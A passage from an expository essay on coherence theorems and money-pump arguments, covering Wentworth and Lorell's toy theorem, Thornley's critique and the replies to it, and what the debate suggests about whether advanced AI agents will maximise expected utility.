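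The restriction to final states is essential because if the agent could earn rewards along the way, we could make any policy optimal by rewarding whatever it does at each step by enough to outweigh everything that comes later. Wentworth and Lorell accept that every system maximises some utility function, but say that coherence is about whether it maximises utility over some specific things. They say this requirement constrains behaviour when those things are far in time from the choices that affect them.

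It also matters that the final state does not record the past, because recording it brings back the trivial result. The same reader rewrites the example so that each of the four final states includes the door as well as the room, and going straight ahead earns 3 points. The policy of going to A from the front and B from the side is then optimal, because the paths from the two doors never meet. Another reader points out more generally that if an agent always starts in the same place and no two paths ever lead to the same state, whatever path it takes is the best way to reach the end of that path.

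If the real world stores a record of everything that happens, a preference about history could in principle be restated as a preference about a later state. A wish never to use one's little finger could be a wish about the exact speeds of air molecules in 2050. The reader who raises this thinks it makes no practical difference, because different paths often lead to states that nobody can tell apart by measurement. Someone who cared only about the contents of a ledger of past actions in 2050 could do as they pleased for 25 years and then alter the ledger. If nobody could ever alter it, caring about the ledger would amount to caring about the whole path.

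The theorem therefore applies directly to an agent that knows only what it holds, because its holdings are part of the world. It does not cover an agent that remembers what it gave up, unless the world contains a record of it. Wentworth and Lorell say a fuller version should probably give the agent a separate memory. That version would also have to handle uncertainty about the current state, which breaks their proof and gives the agent a reason to leave itself notes.

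### Is there a coherence theorem?

The pizza agent's choices do not fit any useful values over pizzas, but it has not lost anything. Writers on AI often make a stronger claim, which Thornley argues against in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He reconstructs the argument for it as follows.

1. There are theorems that an agent will be liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility.
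2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent them as maximising expected utility.

A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. This includes strategies that guarantee a loss or miss a guaranteed gain. Thornley says that no theorem shows that agents who cannot be represented as maximising expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not involve losses, and the other theorems usually cited do not show this either.

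- Savage's theorem derives probabilities as well as utilities from preferences that satisfy certain axioms, but it does not mention dominated strategies either.
- Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief and not its preferences.
- The complete class theorem does connect undominated policies with expected utility, but only for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

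Thornley is right about all three. If the outcomes are things like pizzas, the missing theorem can't be proved, because there is a counterexample. An agent that follows Petersen's rule in a known decision tree without chance events never ends up with an outcome it ranks below another available one, but it can have gaps in its preferences that no utility function can represent.

Some replies disputed what counts as a coherence theorem. Adele Lopez preferred a looser definition from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, on which a coherence theorem links some way of avoiding self-defeating behaviour to some coherent property. Another reader compared Thornley's title to claiming that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem do not always hold. The title does invite this objection, but as Thornley answered, the first premise is false whatever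 people call the theorems.

Yudkowsky, whose essays were among those Thornley had criticised, replied that the complete class theorem also fails to apply to a rock, which has no preferences. He wanted an example of a powerful agent that steers the future, does not look like an expected utility maximiser and is not dominated. Thornley pointed out that we can represent a rock as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete. His own example was an arbitrarily powerful agent that prefers A to A⁻ and has a preferential gap between B and each of them. Yudkowsky asked what this agent would actually do, and added that an agent is also dominated when it forgoes free money. This objection is fair against the status-quo rule, but not against Petersen's rule when the agent can foresee the offers.

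Lucius Bushnaq objected that decision theory is only about outward behaviour. On his view, an agent whose actions fit a utility function is a maximiser for the purposes of the theorems, even if it has internal preference gaps and uses memory to avoid exploitation. Charlie Steiner had similarly argued that Thornley's agent would come to look as if its preferences were complete once it had made enough choices.

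Thornley's answer to Bushnaq is about what counts as an outcome. Imagine an agent that pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla. If it cares about flavours, it is wasting money and has a reason to stop. If it cares about sequences of trades, it may be getting exactly what it wants. We cannot predict whether it will change its behaviour until we specify which it cares about, and once we have, we can also find agents whose preferences have gaps. This seems decisive against the general form of Bushnaq's objection. If we may choose the outcomes after seeing the behaviour, every agent counts as maximising utility, and we cannot use the theorems to predict what an agent will do next. Thornley's answer does not refute Steiner's narrower point, which is the worry that Petersen calls trammelling.

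### What the two sides conclude about AI

Thornley rejects money pumps as a reason to expect that advanced artificial agents will maximise expected utility, but he allows that they might do so for some other reason, such as the way people train them. Grace argues that coherence arguments do imply some pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, but does not claim that every agent must end up goal-directed.

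One participant in the discussion of *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* argued that a system that makes and carries out long-term plans must behave at least approximately as if it were maximising a utility function over things far away from it. The same participant added that utility maximisers are mainly a convenient way to illustrate problems with AI, and that most of the problems remain without them. A critic objected to the first claim because a system can have preferences about the distant future and still have gaps in them, or care about other things too, so it will not necessarily push some quantity as high as it can.

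Every policy maximises some utility function over whole trajectories, including a policy that loses money by trading in circles. Trading this way shows that an agent isn't maximising utility only if we have already assumed that it cares about its money. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, still offers coherence theorems as one reason to expect agents to maximise expected utility, and repeats the usual warning about trading in circles, even though it assigns utilities to whole trajectories.

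*Math for AI safety* also gives a reason unrelated to exploitation. Developers mostly train AI agents by reinforcement learning, which scores their actions with a numerical reward. This specifies something to maximise from the start, but a trained agent need not pursue exactly what its developers scored. According to the same work, a theory that could predict an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance.
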